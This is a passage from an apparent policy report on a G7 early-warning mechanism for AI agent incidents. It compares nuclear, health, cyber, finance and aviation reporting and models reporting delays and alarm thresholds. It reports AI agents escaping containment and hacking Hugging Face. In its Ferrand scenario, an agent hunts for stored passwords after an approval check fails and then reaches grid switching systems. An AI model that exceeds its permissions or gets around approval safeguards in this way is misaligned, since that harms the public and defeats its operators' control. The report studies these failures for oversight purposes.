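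The same attack also shows a flaw in the monitor, which created at least eight entries for it between 20 July and 19 August. This happened because, by the OECD's own account of its method, articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate event. One entry, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. The next day's entry, *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), dates it to 22 July, so a reader could easily take them for two attacks.

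The entries also classify the event differently. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) lists it as a disruption of critical infrastructure, a label assigned by a model, while several other entries list it as harm to property. The last of the eight, *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), is mainly about the company's response, but the monitor counts it as another incident. On 31 August the monitor added *AI Agents Secretly Collude and Attack Systems, Prompting Global Cybersecurity Warnings* (2026), which combines the agents' behaviour and a separate warning from more than 100 technology companies in one entry.

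By contrast, the AI Incident Database groups 12 reports under a single record, *OpenAI Models Reportedly Compromised Hugging Face Production Infrastructure During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. A human editor wrote its timeline, which runs to 25 September, when outside researchers published a reconstruction of the attack. Governments would need people to do similar work on their own reports.

Some entries do not concern a failure. The OECD's *G7 Shares Concerns Over AI-Enabled Cyberattack Risks to Financial Systems* records a planned meeting of finance ministers as an AI hazard and calls the model they intended to discuss "Claude Mutos", apparently a garbled form of Claude Mythos.

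A more serious problem for early warning is that a news-based monitor contains only what journalists have already reported. No one could have learned of the Medicare break-in from it during the 97 days before Albanese announced it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that news-based databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies, so a faulty agent from a small Italian firm might never appear. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would improve completeness more than speed.

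### Counting use as well as failures

Even a complete and accurate count of incidents can mislead if nobody knows how much people use the agents. Suppose one payments agent causes 12 incidents in 3 million payments and a rival causes 4 in 200,000. The first has three times as many incidents, but the rival's incident rate is five times as high, at 20 per million payments against 4.

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare news-based incident counts with official ones. California requires companies testing them to report collisions within ten days and to declare the miles driven each year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared those reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The official records contain up to 22 collisions a month, and the database at most four incidents. The two series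 hardly rose and fell together (their correlation was 0.12, where 1 is perfect). When Abraham and colleagues used each series to classify months into phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", the results agreed 15% of the time, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

The comparison is a little unfair to the database, since companies must report minor bumps that no newspaper would cover. But it is still strong evidence against using news to judge whether a technology is becoming more dangerous. From late 2020 to late 2024, the number of incidents was flat but the rate per million miles fell, though the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

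Abraham and colleagues had more success when they read the news reports themselves and used what they knew about the industry. They identified when Waymo and Cruise began driving in California and when Cruise stopped, and these dates matched important changes in the official data. They had already seen those data, so this was not a blind test, but it suggests that a G7 analysis team should include people who know how hospitals and grids use agents, as well as statisticians.

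Duplicates and missing usage figures can together distort a trend. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found eight US entries on chatbots and self-harm in the OECD's monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an apparent tenfold rise. After they removed duplicates and articles that combined several stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

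Mengesha and colleagues then estimated the size of the problem from other sources, mainly OpenAI's figures. By their estimate, conversations in which users sought help with thoughts of self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million, while those in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of bad responses grew by about 70%, but their share of the conversations in which users sought help fell from 60% to 33%. The researchers have only medium confidence in these numbers, which assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT.

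For AI agents, the right measure of use depends on the task. Use can be counted in payments or prescriptions for an agent that handles separate cases, and in hours of operation for one that runs a pumping station. Developers could supply totals for models they host, but nobody has them for open-weight models that customers run themselves. The totals also need frequent updates because use can grow quickly. Matias and Zhang mention that Meta's Muse, a system for agents released in September, quickly reached over four million users. Reports about such a system would multiply within weeks even if it were unusually safe. Contact points should collect monthly usage figures for each widely used agent, by sector, alongside the incident reports.

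### What pooling gains

Pooling reports shortens the wait before a pattern becomes visible. Suppose that a certain type of failure happens *r* times a month in each country, that operators report a share *p* of those failures, and that analysts need *k* reports to recognise a pattern. With *n* countries pooling their reports, the average wait in months is:

wait = k / (n × r × p)

If the failure happens once every two months in each country (*r* = 0.5), operators report 40% of cases (*p* = 0.4), and analysts need three reports, one country alone waits an average of 15 months for them. Seven countries pooling their reports wait about 2.1 months. If operators report a smaller share of cases, both waits are longer, but the pooled wait is still one-seventh as long.

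| Share of failures reported | One country | Seven countries |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15 months | 2.1 months |
| 10% | 60 months | 8.6 months |
| 6% | 100 months | 14.3 months |

The lowest share in the table comes from medicine. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, which found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported. A compulsory rule with penalties should do better, but only for failures that operators recognise. Raising the reported share from 10% to 40% would shorten the wait as much as quadrupling the number of participating countries.

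The formula gives averages, and actual waits can vary widely when there are few reports. With seven countries and 40% reporting, the third report would still take more than four months to arrive about 8% of the time. Analysts need only one report if the first identifies the exact agent and weakness, as Nordtal's nearly did. The average wait then falls to five months for one country and three weeks for seven.

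The calculation assumes that failures happen at the same steady rate in each country, independently of one another, and that analysts recognise every report of the same type. All of these assumptions can fail:

- **Unequal use.** Suppose the United States had half of all the failures in the seven countries and the other six shared the rest equally. Alone, the United States would wait about 4.3 months and each of the others about 26. Together they would still wait 2.1. Pooling would therefore halve the American wait but cut everyone else's by more than 90%, which gives the United States the weakest reason to take part.
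- **Shared causes.** If a faulty update reaches all countries on the same day, reports arrive in a cluster, and one country might recognise the problem within a week. The foreign reports would then mainly show how far it had spread.
- **Inconsistent descriptions.** If officials code half of the cases under another heading, the effect is the same as halving *p*, and the wait doubles.
- **Shared silence.** One developer's contracts might discourage customers in every country from reporting. Adding countries would not help much with that developer's agents.

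In 2011, medical staff in Israel missed a real pattern of this kind after the formula of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine, changed. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* recounts that patients reported symptoms of hormonal imbalance, but staff did not know about the new formula and did not connect the symptoms to it. Similar changes had already led to hundreds of reports in Denmark in 2006 and New Zealand in 2007. The licence holder had not properly informed the Israeli health ministry of this, and the ministry could otherwise have taken precautions. If all three governments had exchanged information directly, the ministry would have had another source.

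### False alarms and missed alarms

Analysts would have too many pooled reports to notice every change by eye, so they would set alarms. Suppose one type of failure normally produces two reports a month across the G7, and an alarm sounds at six. If reports arrive independently, chance alone will set off the alarm in about 1.7% of months. Analysts who watched 50 such types of failure would have nearly one false alarm a month.

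They could raise the threshold, but then they would miss more real problems. The table shows what happens with three thresholds if the true rate of one type of failure triples from two reports a month to six.

| Alarm sounds at | False alarms across 50 types | Chance of noticing the tripled rate in the first month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 reports | About 7 a month | 85% |
| 6 reports | Nearly 1 a month | 55% |
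| 8 reports | About 1 every 18 months | 26% |

Disease surveillance has the same difficulty. *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* tested a range of methods on simulated data and found none reliable enough for a large system. The methods that rarely raised false alarms missed most outbreaks, and the ones that caught most outbreaks raised so many false alarms that they could overwhelm investigators.

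Real outbreaks are also rare, so most alarms can be false even when a method is accurate. *Assessing 3 Outbreak Detection Algorithms in an Electronic Syndromic Surveillance System* reports results from naval ships and bases in Peru. At one site, the algorithms detected the only outbreak and raised no alarm 97.4% of the rest of the time, but only 20% of their alarms signaled a real outbreak.

A fixed threshold would become useless as the use of agents grew. If use doubled, the normal number of reports for each type of failure would rise from two to four a month, and an alarm set at six would sound in about a fifth of all months. Across 50 types of failure, that is about 11 false alarms a month, even though agents had not become less safe. Analysts with usage figures could raise the threshold as use increased.

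Using fewer types would also reduce false alarms. Ten types would produce one about every six months, but a broad type such as "agent exceeded its permissions" would count a power cut and a misfiled invoice together. A better approach is to use counts only for minor failures and have a person read every report of a severe one. If a grid operator loses control of its switching systems, nobody should wait for five more such reports before responding.

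### When publicity raises the count

News coverage can set off an alarm even when agents fail no more often than before. When patients in New Zealand switched to a generic version of an antidepressant, the national centre for drug reactions received an average of six reports a month before the media covered the change. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* found that the average rose to 25.5 after newspaper stories and to 79 during four months of television coverage. Some patients may have felt worse because they expected to (the "nocebo" effect in the title), and others may only have become more likely to report.

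France had an even larger surge in 2017, when the formula of Levothyrox, another thyroid medicine, changed amid wide media coverage. Patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects that year, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, or 42% of the usual yearly total for all drugs. Most concerned the new formula. Researchers looked for a pharmacological explanation but could not find one. French officials received so many reports that the number was hard to interpret, whereas Israeli officials had received too few about a similar change.

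For AI agents, publicity would mostly raise *p*, the share of failures that operators notice and report. If *p* rose from 10% to 40%, the number of reports would quadruple even if agents failed no more often. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a further distortion, in which reports first rise with public attention, making growing use look more harmful than it is, and later fall as incidents become too routine to cover. The OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* is consistent with this, since the number of incidents and hazards in the OECD's monitor has risen but stayed stable as a proportion of all AI-related news.

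The extra reports are still worth having, because many describe real failures that nobody had looked for before, such as the Medicare break-in. But analysts need to know which reports were prompted by publicity. They can sort failures by when they happened instead of when they were reported, and compare the agent in the news with similar agents that are not. They can also check records that don't depend on anyone's decision to report, such as a grid's log of power cuts. If reports quadruple while power cuts stay level, publicity probably caused the increase in reports.

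The mechanism's own warnings would cause the same problem. An alert about Ferrand's agent would prompt dozens of utilities to search their logs and reply, and an alarm that counted those replies as new incidents would go off again.

### Lead time

Lead time measures how early a warning is. It is the gap between the arrival of the warning and the arrival of the harm:

lead time = time the failure takes to spread − (detection + triage + reporting clock + relay + analysis)

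Triage is the operator's decision about how serious the event is, and relay is passing the report between governments and on to other operators. The next table applies the formula to two invented failures. In one, hospitals gradually install a defective model update over 90 days, and it makes their agents leave out allergies when they copy patients' records. In the other, an agent uses stolen passwords to break into one company after another.

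| Stage | Defect in a model update | Agent with stolen passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 21 days | 12 hours |
| Triage | 2 days | 2 hours |
| Reporting clock, if the operator uses all of it | 1 day | 24 hours |
| Relay | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Analysis | 10 days | 4 hours |
| **Total** | About 34 days | 44 hours |
| Time the failure takes to spread | 90 days | 36 hours |
| **Lead time** | About 56 days | None (8 hours too late) |

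In the hospital case, the warning reaches about 62% of hospitals before they install the update. Detection takes up most of the time before the warning, so cutting the reporting deadline from a day to an hour would make almost no difference. If detection and notification took 83 days, as they did in the Medicare case, the warning would help fewer than 8% of hospitals. These figures assume that hospitals update gradually. If the developer hosts the model and updates it for everyone at once, all hospitals are exposed on the first day, and a warning can only shorten the harm.

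The time allowed for reporting matters far more in the case of the agent with stolen passwords, where it accounts for over half of the delay. If the first victim phoned its contact point within an hour, the warning would arrive after 21 hours and leave the remaining targets 15 hours to change their passwords. A deadline of 24 hours is therefore a reasonable outer limit, but the form should include a request to phone immediately if the person reporting suspects that a failure is spreading.

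No exchange between governments could keep up with a failure like the Flash Crash, which took minutes. For such cases, the experts convened by the Future Society recommend circuit breakers, preset triggers that stop a system automatically. Stock exchanges already use them to halt trading when prices move too violently. At Nordtal, seven minutes passed between the failure of the approval tool and the agent's login to the switching system. No human warning could have prevented the power cut, but a circuit breaker that suspended the agent when approval failed could have. Shared reports of past failures can help operators decide where to install circuit breakers, but they can't give early warning of failures this fast.

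A late warning can still lead people to look for damage. The public learned only on 28 July, twelve days after Hugging Face's disclosure, that the agents had hacked other companies' accounts too. The OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) records that one of those accounts belonged to a customer of Modal Labs. During those twelve days, a notice with the attackers' network addresses could have prompted other companies to check their logs.

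### An alert about Ferrand's agent

An alert would be most useful when the evidence behind it is weakest. Alert levels deal with this by matching the action to the strength of the evidence. Suppose a power cut costs a utility €500,000, an engineer's check of the agent's permissions costs €200, and running the grid without the agent costs €20,000. The check is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.04% chance of preventing a power cut, while turning the agent off needs more than a 4% chance of preventing one. A single provisional notice can therefore justify the check even if most such notices prove wrong.

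Three levels would probably be enough.

| Level | Evidence | Recipients | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | One credible report of a weakness that others may share | Contact points, operators known to use the agent, and its builder | Check permissions and logs; keep the agent running |
| Warning | A second case, or a confirmed cause | Also sector regulators, the model's developer and operators that use related products | Remove the dangerous access; prepare to work without the agent |
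| Emergency | Harm that is continuing or spreading in more than one country | Also ministers, emergency services and the public | Turn the agent off and run the service by hand |

On the night of 3 March, Nordtal's notice would justify a **watch**. The French contact point would phone the utilities on its register that run Ferrand's agent and ask them to check whether it can reach any switching accounts. It would also call Ferrand, whose engineers know which other products use the same scaffolding. The alert would be marked amber and state that an intruder may have been involved and that details could change.

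The next morning, an analyst searches for failed approval steps and finds the Canadian water company's report from February. Ferrand confirms that both agents use the same scaffolding, and the contact points raise the alert to a **warning**. The water company's agent had done the same thing earlier in February, before Ferrand updated Nordtal's agent on the 24th. This suggests that the fault is older than the update and that going back to the previous version, as some utilities might otherwise have done, would not help.

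Each recipient of the warning can do something different. Utilities and water companies remove stored passwords and disconnect their agents from control systems, while Ferrand rewrites its scaffolding. The model's developer checks whether agents from other firms behave the same way when approval fails. Regulators ask whether operators have enough staff on duty to take over by hand.

The value of the early alert depends on how often the conditions for another failure arise. If 40 utilities use the agent and the approval tool fails at each one once every 200 days, it fails somewhere every five days on average. Waiting for the final report on 31 March would have left time for five or six such failures. Not all would have caused a power cut, but each would have given an agent the same reason to search for a password.

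An **emergency** would follow if agents in France and Canada began switching loads while the warning was in force. Turning off every copy at once would also be dangerous, because dozens of control rooms would have to schedule power by hand on the same evening. Grid operators would need to agree on an order for shutting the agents down, starting with those that could still reach switching systems.

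Operators should answer every alert with one of three replies: they do not use the agent, they have checked it and found nothing, or they have found the weakness. If 40 utilities reply and nine have found a stored password, the analysts know how common the weakness is and who still needs help. They can lower the alert to a watch once those nine have removed the passwords, and close it when all 40 have installed Ferrand's corrected version. If nobody finds the weakness, the contact points should withdraw the alert and tell everyone who received it, including Ferrand's customers.

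## What cross-border reporting has achieved in other fields

A warning about Ferrand's agent would help only if Germany sent it promptly and other governments responded sensibly. Nobody has tested such warnings for AI agents, but governments have exchanged warnings about nuclear accidents and epidemics for decades, and more recently about cyberattacks. Financial regulators have also agreed on a common reporting format. The table compares these systems with the American national system for confidential reports from aviation staff, which many proposals for AI use as a model.

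| System | Origin | Trigger | Clock | Channel | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention (nuclear) | 1986, after Chernobyl | Accident whose radioactive release could affect safety in another country | "Forthwith" | National contact points, directly or through the UN's nuclear agency | Treaty without penalties |
| International Health Regulations | 1969, widened in 2005 | Event that may be an international health emergency | 24 hours after assessment | National focal point to the World Health Organization (WHO) | Binding on states, without penalties |
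| EU cyber networks | 2016 and 2020 | Significant incident, especially one that concerns several member states | "Without undue delay" | National response teams and crisis officials | EU law |
| FIRE (finance) | 2025 | Left to each regulator | Left to each regulator | Firm to its own regulator | Voluntary format |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System (US) | 1975 | Anything the reporter considers unsafe | None, but 10 days to qualify for immunity | Aviation staff to NASA | Voluntary |

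### Nuclear accidents

The Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later, and Moscow announced the accident that evening. Governments adopted the Early Notification Convention five months after the explosion. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

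The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), reproduced by the Centre for International Law, requires a state to notify the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The state then sends details such as the suspected cause, weather forecasts and radiation readings. It only has to send the data it has at the time, which avoids the wait for complete information that delayed OpenAI's notice to Australia. Each party must also keep a contact point available at all times. States may report lesser accidents voluntarily, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

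Enforcement is weak. The state where an accident happens judges for itself whether the event meets the threshold, and it can opt out of the Convention's binding dispute-settlement procedures.

The IAEA (2011) recorded its response to the Fukushima accident almost minute by minute. The earthquake struck Japan at 05:46 UTC on 11 March 2011. The agency's seismic centre alerted its emergency manager 56 minutes later to possible damage at four nuclear plants, and at 07:21 the manager contacted Japan's nuclear regulator. In a formal message logged at 08:45, Japan mentioned only the Onagawa plant. Its next formal message, at 09:45, also named Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors melted down.

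The IAEA had its own source of information about the Fukushima accident, so it began asking questions before it received an official notice. Japan supplied its reports under the Convention's voluntary clause, even though this was the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl. This shows that a state may cooperate without accepting a duty to do so, which is a reason for a G7 mechanism to make voluntary reports easy to send.

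The exchange also needed many people, and the G7 has no comparable staff. Up to 20 staff worked each shift in the first weeks, and more than 200 had volunteered for shifts by mid-May. By early June the agency had published over 1,100 documents on a restricted website for official contact points, and another 37 countries had sent radiation measurements.

When a state denies an accident, other countries' instruments may still detect it. Monitoring stations picked up a cloud of radioactive ruthenium over much of Europe in September and October 2017. *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release* reports that the IAEA asked European networks for their measurements so that it could recommend protective measures if necessary. The agency also queried 43 states in the region, but none reported an event that could explain the cloud.

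Atmospheric models pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia operates the Mayak nuclear complex, but Russian authorities denied that Mayak was involved. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020) analysed an air filter from Vienna and found isotopes that matched spent fuel from a Russian type of civilian reactor. It concluded that the release most likely came from reprocessing such fuel at Mayak. No country had given notice under the Convention, but other governments had at least learned from radiation monitoring that something was wrong.

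Contact can also fail during a conflict. In March 2026 the IAEA (2026) reported that Iran's nuclear regulator had not responded to the IAEA's emergency centre during military operations. Monitors in neighbouring countries showed no rise in radiation. By 4 April the regulator was reporting incidents on *Events*, the IAEA's public list, the same day it learned of them.

Contact points need practice because serious events are rare. In its 2025 safety report, the IAEA counted 35 events that states communicated through its exchange system during the reporting period. It also held 13 exercises, including a 36-hour simulation of an emergency at a Romanian power plant, and regularly tested its communication channels. A G7 mechanism should also run exercises and test its channels regularly, to avoid another unread email like the one about the Medicare break-in.

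### A severity scale is not an alarm

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) helps governments explain to the public how significant an event is. The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed it in 1990. It has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below, and it also covers failures of safety measures that had no actual consequences. States use it voluntarily. The IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* warns against using the scale to trigger an emergency response.

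The IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011) records that Japan rated the accident at level 4 on 12 March, and that the rating rose to level 5 on 18 March and to level 7, the highest, on 12 April. The last change followed a new estimate of the total release and a decision to treat three reactors as a single event. Nuclear experts needed a month to settle on the top rating, even though they had instruments, an agreed unit of radioactivity and a severity scale that was 21 years old.

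The public list of rated events can be slower still. In November 2026, Mexico posted the theft of medical isotopes within three days, but Britain took more than nine months to post a worker's radiation exposure from October 2025. Detecting the exposure may have taken some of that time. The list is useful for comparing incidents later. A G7 mechanism should likewise leave any severity score out of the first notice and add it once the facts are clearer.

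### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations originally covered six diseases, and states later reduced the list to cholera, yellow fever and plague (PAHO, *International Health Regulations (2005)*, 2024). A dangerous new disease would not have been on the list. The 2005 revision replaced the list with a test for any potential public health emergency of international concern. California's fixed list of critical safety incidents has a similar weakness, since the state judged that the attack on Hugging Face fit none of the categories.

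Under the test, a state must notify WHO of an event that meets at least two of four criteria: its impact on public health is serious, it is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk that it will spread abroad, and there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade.

Article 6 of the amended International Health Regulations, as published by the Council of the European Union, gives a state 24 hours after assessing an event to notify WHO through its national focal point. In Britain, the UK Health Security Agency provides a contact at all hours, according to its *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*. The agency also encourages discussion with WHO about significant events below the notification threshold.

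The 24 hours start only after a state has noticed the outbreak and assessed it. The Regulations expect states to assess urgent events within 48 hours of noticing them. Despite the short legal deadline, a report can still come long after the first patient falls ill, and the same is true of incidents involving AI agents.

#### 2009: a fast notice and a costly response

In April 2009, American laboratories identified a new influenza virus in two children in California. The United States notified WHO on 18 April, and WHO declared an international emergency on 25 April. Reporting was quick once scientists had found the virus, but people in Mexico had already been falling ill.

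Mexico suffered for being at the centre of the outbreak. Argentina and Cuba suspended flights, and several countries restricted pork imports even though people do not catch influenza by eating pork. The economists Dunia Rassy and Richard Smith later estimated that Mexico lost almost a million foreign visitors and about $2.8 billion in tourism over five months. Some of these visitors would have stayed away even without government restrictions, so the figure is an upper limit on what the restrictions cost.

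#### 2014: a notice that did not lead to an alarm

Guinea's Ebola outbreak became known internationally in March 2014. WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August, by which time the disease had killed more than 900 people in West Africa. Internal documents obtained by the Associated Press show that WHO officials had worried in June that a declaration could anger the affected countries and harm their economies.

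Faster reporting alone would not have fixed this, since WHO had known about the outbreak for over four months. The watch level proposed for agent incidents would reduce the problem. Health officials have considered a similar intermediate alert, discussed in Devex's *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies?*, but WHO's member states rejected an "early action alert" when they amended the Regulations in 2024.

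#### 2019 to 2020: incomplete reports

WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, when its staff found a public statement by the city's health commission. It asked China for information the next day and received details on 3 January. It declared an emergency on 30 January, a week after its advisers failed to agree on whether to do so.

*Functioning of the International Health Regulations During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, from the World Federation of Public Health Associations, summarises an official review of the regulations. The review found that early warning had not worked as intended, several countries' first reports were incomplete, and people were slow to recognise human-to-human transmission. A first report can therefore arrive on time but omit the most important fact.

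In November 2020 the review committee's chair presented preliminary findings (WHO, 2020). The committee saw a need to understand why some countries were reluctant to report early and whether incentives would help. It also considered media reports and rumours useful for surveillance, which fits how WHO first heard of the Wuhan cases.

#### When reporting brings punishment

States have good reason to expect that a candid report will hurt them. About 100 of WHO's members imposed travel measures beyond its recommendations during the pandemic, according to Devex's *WHO's independent body recommends review to draw lessons from pandemic*. They usually did so because they were uncertain about the virus and doubted that their own health services could cope. The Regulations let states protect their populations with such measures, which limits what WHO can promise a country that reports.

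South Africa's experience was particularly discouraging. It reported the variant later named Omicron on 24 November 2021, and all the G7 countries restricted travel from southern Africa within about a week. The South African government complained that other countries were punishing it for its ability to detect new variants. The variant was already present elsewhere, so the restrictions did more to harm South Africa than to contain the virus.

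This shows that the fear is reasonable and that G7 governments have themselves penalised an early reporter, though it does not prove that fear delayed any particular report, since governments rarely admit such a motive. For AI agents, the equivalent penalty would be banning a company's product across Europe after one provisional notice. The members should agree to publish their reasons for any restriction that goes beyond the current alert level. Such an agreement would offer only partial protection, because under the Regulations states are already supposed to justify restrictions that seriously disrupt travel or trade, and many exceeded WHO's advice anyway.

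The amended Regulations have applied since 19 September 2025, according to WHO. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025. A government that declined new duties to report diseases might also resist new duties to report agent failures, though it could treat the two differently.

### Cyberattacks in the EU

The EU connects national cyber officials through two networks. A 2016 directive created the first, which links the technical teams that respond to security incidents. The second, EU-CyCLONe, was launched in 2020 and links the officials who manage large cyber crises. The NIS2 directive later gave it a legal basis. Technical teams can exchange details of an attack while CyCLONe's members assess its consequences and advise political leaders.

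Each EU member state filters the reports it receives from operators. When a significant incident concerns two or more member states, the national authorities must inform the other affected countries and ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. They also send ENISA an anonymised summary of incidents every three months. This system resembles the combined design proposed for the G7, except that EU law obliges member states to take part.

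The first large test of the technical network was WannaCry, a malicious program that began encrypting files around the world on 12 May 2017. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. National teams shared technical information, but the most important breakthrough came when a British security researcher studying a copy of the program registered a web address that it contacted before running. This stopped most of its spread the same day.

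Many WannaCry victims could have protected themselves before the attack. Microsoft had released a security update on 14 March, and the English health service's IT agency sent alerts about it in March and April. WannaCry still disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 health service trusts. Operators could also fail to act on an alert about Ferrand's agent, so contact points should call any operator that does not reply.

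A faulty software update can spread even faster than an attack. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines used by hospitals, airlines and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later. Even the EU's legal duty to share information without undue delay could not have protected those computers in time. Governments could help only with recovery, such as by passing on verified repair instructions and warning about criminals who offered false ones.

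CyCLONe is harder to assess than the technical network because its members work largely in confidence. It shows that governments are willing to separate technical exchange from crisis management, but outsiders have much less evidence of how much time it saves.

### A common format for financial incidents

A bank that operates in several countries may have to report one incident to several regulators on different forms. In 2021, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from the G20 countries and other financial centres, found that authorities disagreed about which incidents firms should report, how to measure severity, how quickly reports should arrive and how to use them.

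A ransomware attack on ION, a supplier of trading software, began on 31 January 2023 and affected 42 of its clients. Some brokers had to process trades by hand, and the US derivatives regulator postponed its weekly report on traders' positions because firms could not supply accurate data on time. The attack on one supplier disrupted firms that answered to different regulators, much as a fault in Ferrand's agent could disrupt utilities in several countries.

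The Board published the final version of its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) in April 2025. It provides common definitions and questions about an incident, its effects and its resolution, for use in first notices, updates and final reports. It covers operational failures as well as cyberattacks, so a bank could use it to report an AI agent's mistake. A machine-readable version makes reports easier to compare.

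Each authority chooses whether to use FIRE and how much of it to adopt. FIRE does not specify which incidents firms must report, set deadlines or send reports between countries. British regulators took the draft format into account when they proposed new reporting rules in December 2024. The EU prepared its own templates for DORA before FIRE was final, so banks do not all use a single form despite the agreement on a common format.

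The ION attack happened before FIRE existed, and the format is still too new to have a track record. FIRE's history does suggest how slowly governments might agree on a form for agent incidents. The Board took more than three years to turn its 2021 findings into a voluntary format, even with a permanent secretariat and members who already worked together. The OECD's reporting framework would give the G7 a head start.

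### Confidential reports in aviation

The American aviation reporting system grew out of a near miss that one airline did not share widely. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood their instructions while approaching Dulles airport near Washington and narrowly avoided a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but about six weeks later, on 1 December, a TWA crew made a similar mistake on the same approach, and all 92 people on board died.

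The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, and NASA took over the handling of reports the next year. Pilots had been reluctant to admit mistakes to the FAA because it could suspend their licences, which NASA cannot do. NASA staff can call the person who filed a report to clarify what happened, and they then remove names and other identifying details before adding the report to the database.

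Reporters also receive limited immunity. If a pilot accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty, although it can still record the violation. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and pilots with a recent violation on record do not qualify. An equivalent for AI would protect an engineer who reported that an agent had bypassed a safeguard by mistake, but not a manager who had knowingly turned the safeguard off.

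According to Wei and Heim, the system has received more than two million reports, an average of roughly 40,000 a year. They attribute its success to confidentiality, protection from enforcement and the aviation industry's early involvement. Because these features were introduced together, nobody can say how many reports protection from enforcement produced on its own.

A railway system based on the same model, also run by NASA, has done far worse. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they considered it ineffective. Confidentiality therefore does not guarantee participation. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies, which compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information, would cooperate as airlines have. Labour unions helped to run other voluntary aviation programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions.

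Even two million reports cannot show how often a type of error occurs, because people choose whether to report, and those who want immunity have more reason to. NASA does not verify every account. Publicity could also raise the number of reports, as it did for medicines. Removing names makes it difficult to follow up with the people who reported years later. Confidential reports about AI agents could reveal a new kind of failure, but they could not show which company's agents were safest.

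### Comparing nine industries

Wei and Heim placed the aviation system in a wider comparison of nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, railways, workplace safety and healthcare. They chose industries with well-established reporting, reviewed the research on them, and classified selected systems by seven features:

- the policy goal
- who sends and receives reports
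- whether reports concern safety, security or rights
- how close an event must come to causing harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory
- who can learn the reporter's identity
- what happens after a report arrives

Their main conclusion is that one system rarely serves both learning and punishment well, so they suggest separate systems. Compulsory reports usually cover severe harm and go to a regulator, while voluntary channels collect near misses and weaknesses that nobody would otherwise have to disclose. For severe AI incidents, they favour a quick initial report that the company can later amend.

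The value of reporting near misses is clearest in healthcare. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. A scheme limited to serious injuries would have excluded nearly all of those reports. But they share the Frontier Model Forum's concern that a low threshold can flood a system with reports.

Companies exploit vague rules. American car makers avoided handing over documents to a safety regulator by denying that faults were defects or that they affected safety. One later recalled vehicles for the problems the regulator had identified. Some states' data breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap. For agent incidents, companies would probably make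 similar arguments about what counts as "significant" or "critical" unless governments defined these terms with examples.

Reports from several sources can fill gaps. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife, in which most reports came from one central system but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports on their own and added information to another 7%. Pesticide reporting is broader, involving farm workers, doctors, laboratories, state governments and international bodies. AI agents resemble pesticides in that the people who see the harm may have no connection with the company that made the product.

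Having too many separate reporting channels is also a problem. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies had at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlapped. A G7 mechanism that only added another form would make this worse. Members should let a company's existing cyber or financial report count as its agent report if it contains the necessary information.

The study covers only American industries, and all nine were chosen because they had robust reporting systems, so it cannot show whether similar industries became safer without such systems. It does not weigh the benefits of reporting against the costs. It also leaves out security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, although a G7 warning system would need to cover events such as the hijacking of a hospital agent.

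### How far the comparison holds

Nuclear reporting has an agreed unit of measurement, so laboratories in Vienna and Budapest can measure the same ruthenium and compare their results. Officials have no such unit for an AI agent's loss of control. They can count stolen files or hours without electricity, but these figures measure the damage, and an agent that causes little damage on its first escape may still be dangerous.

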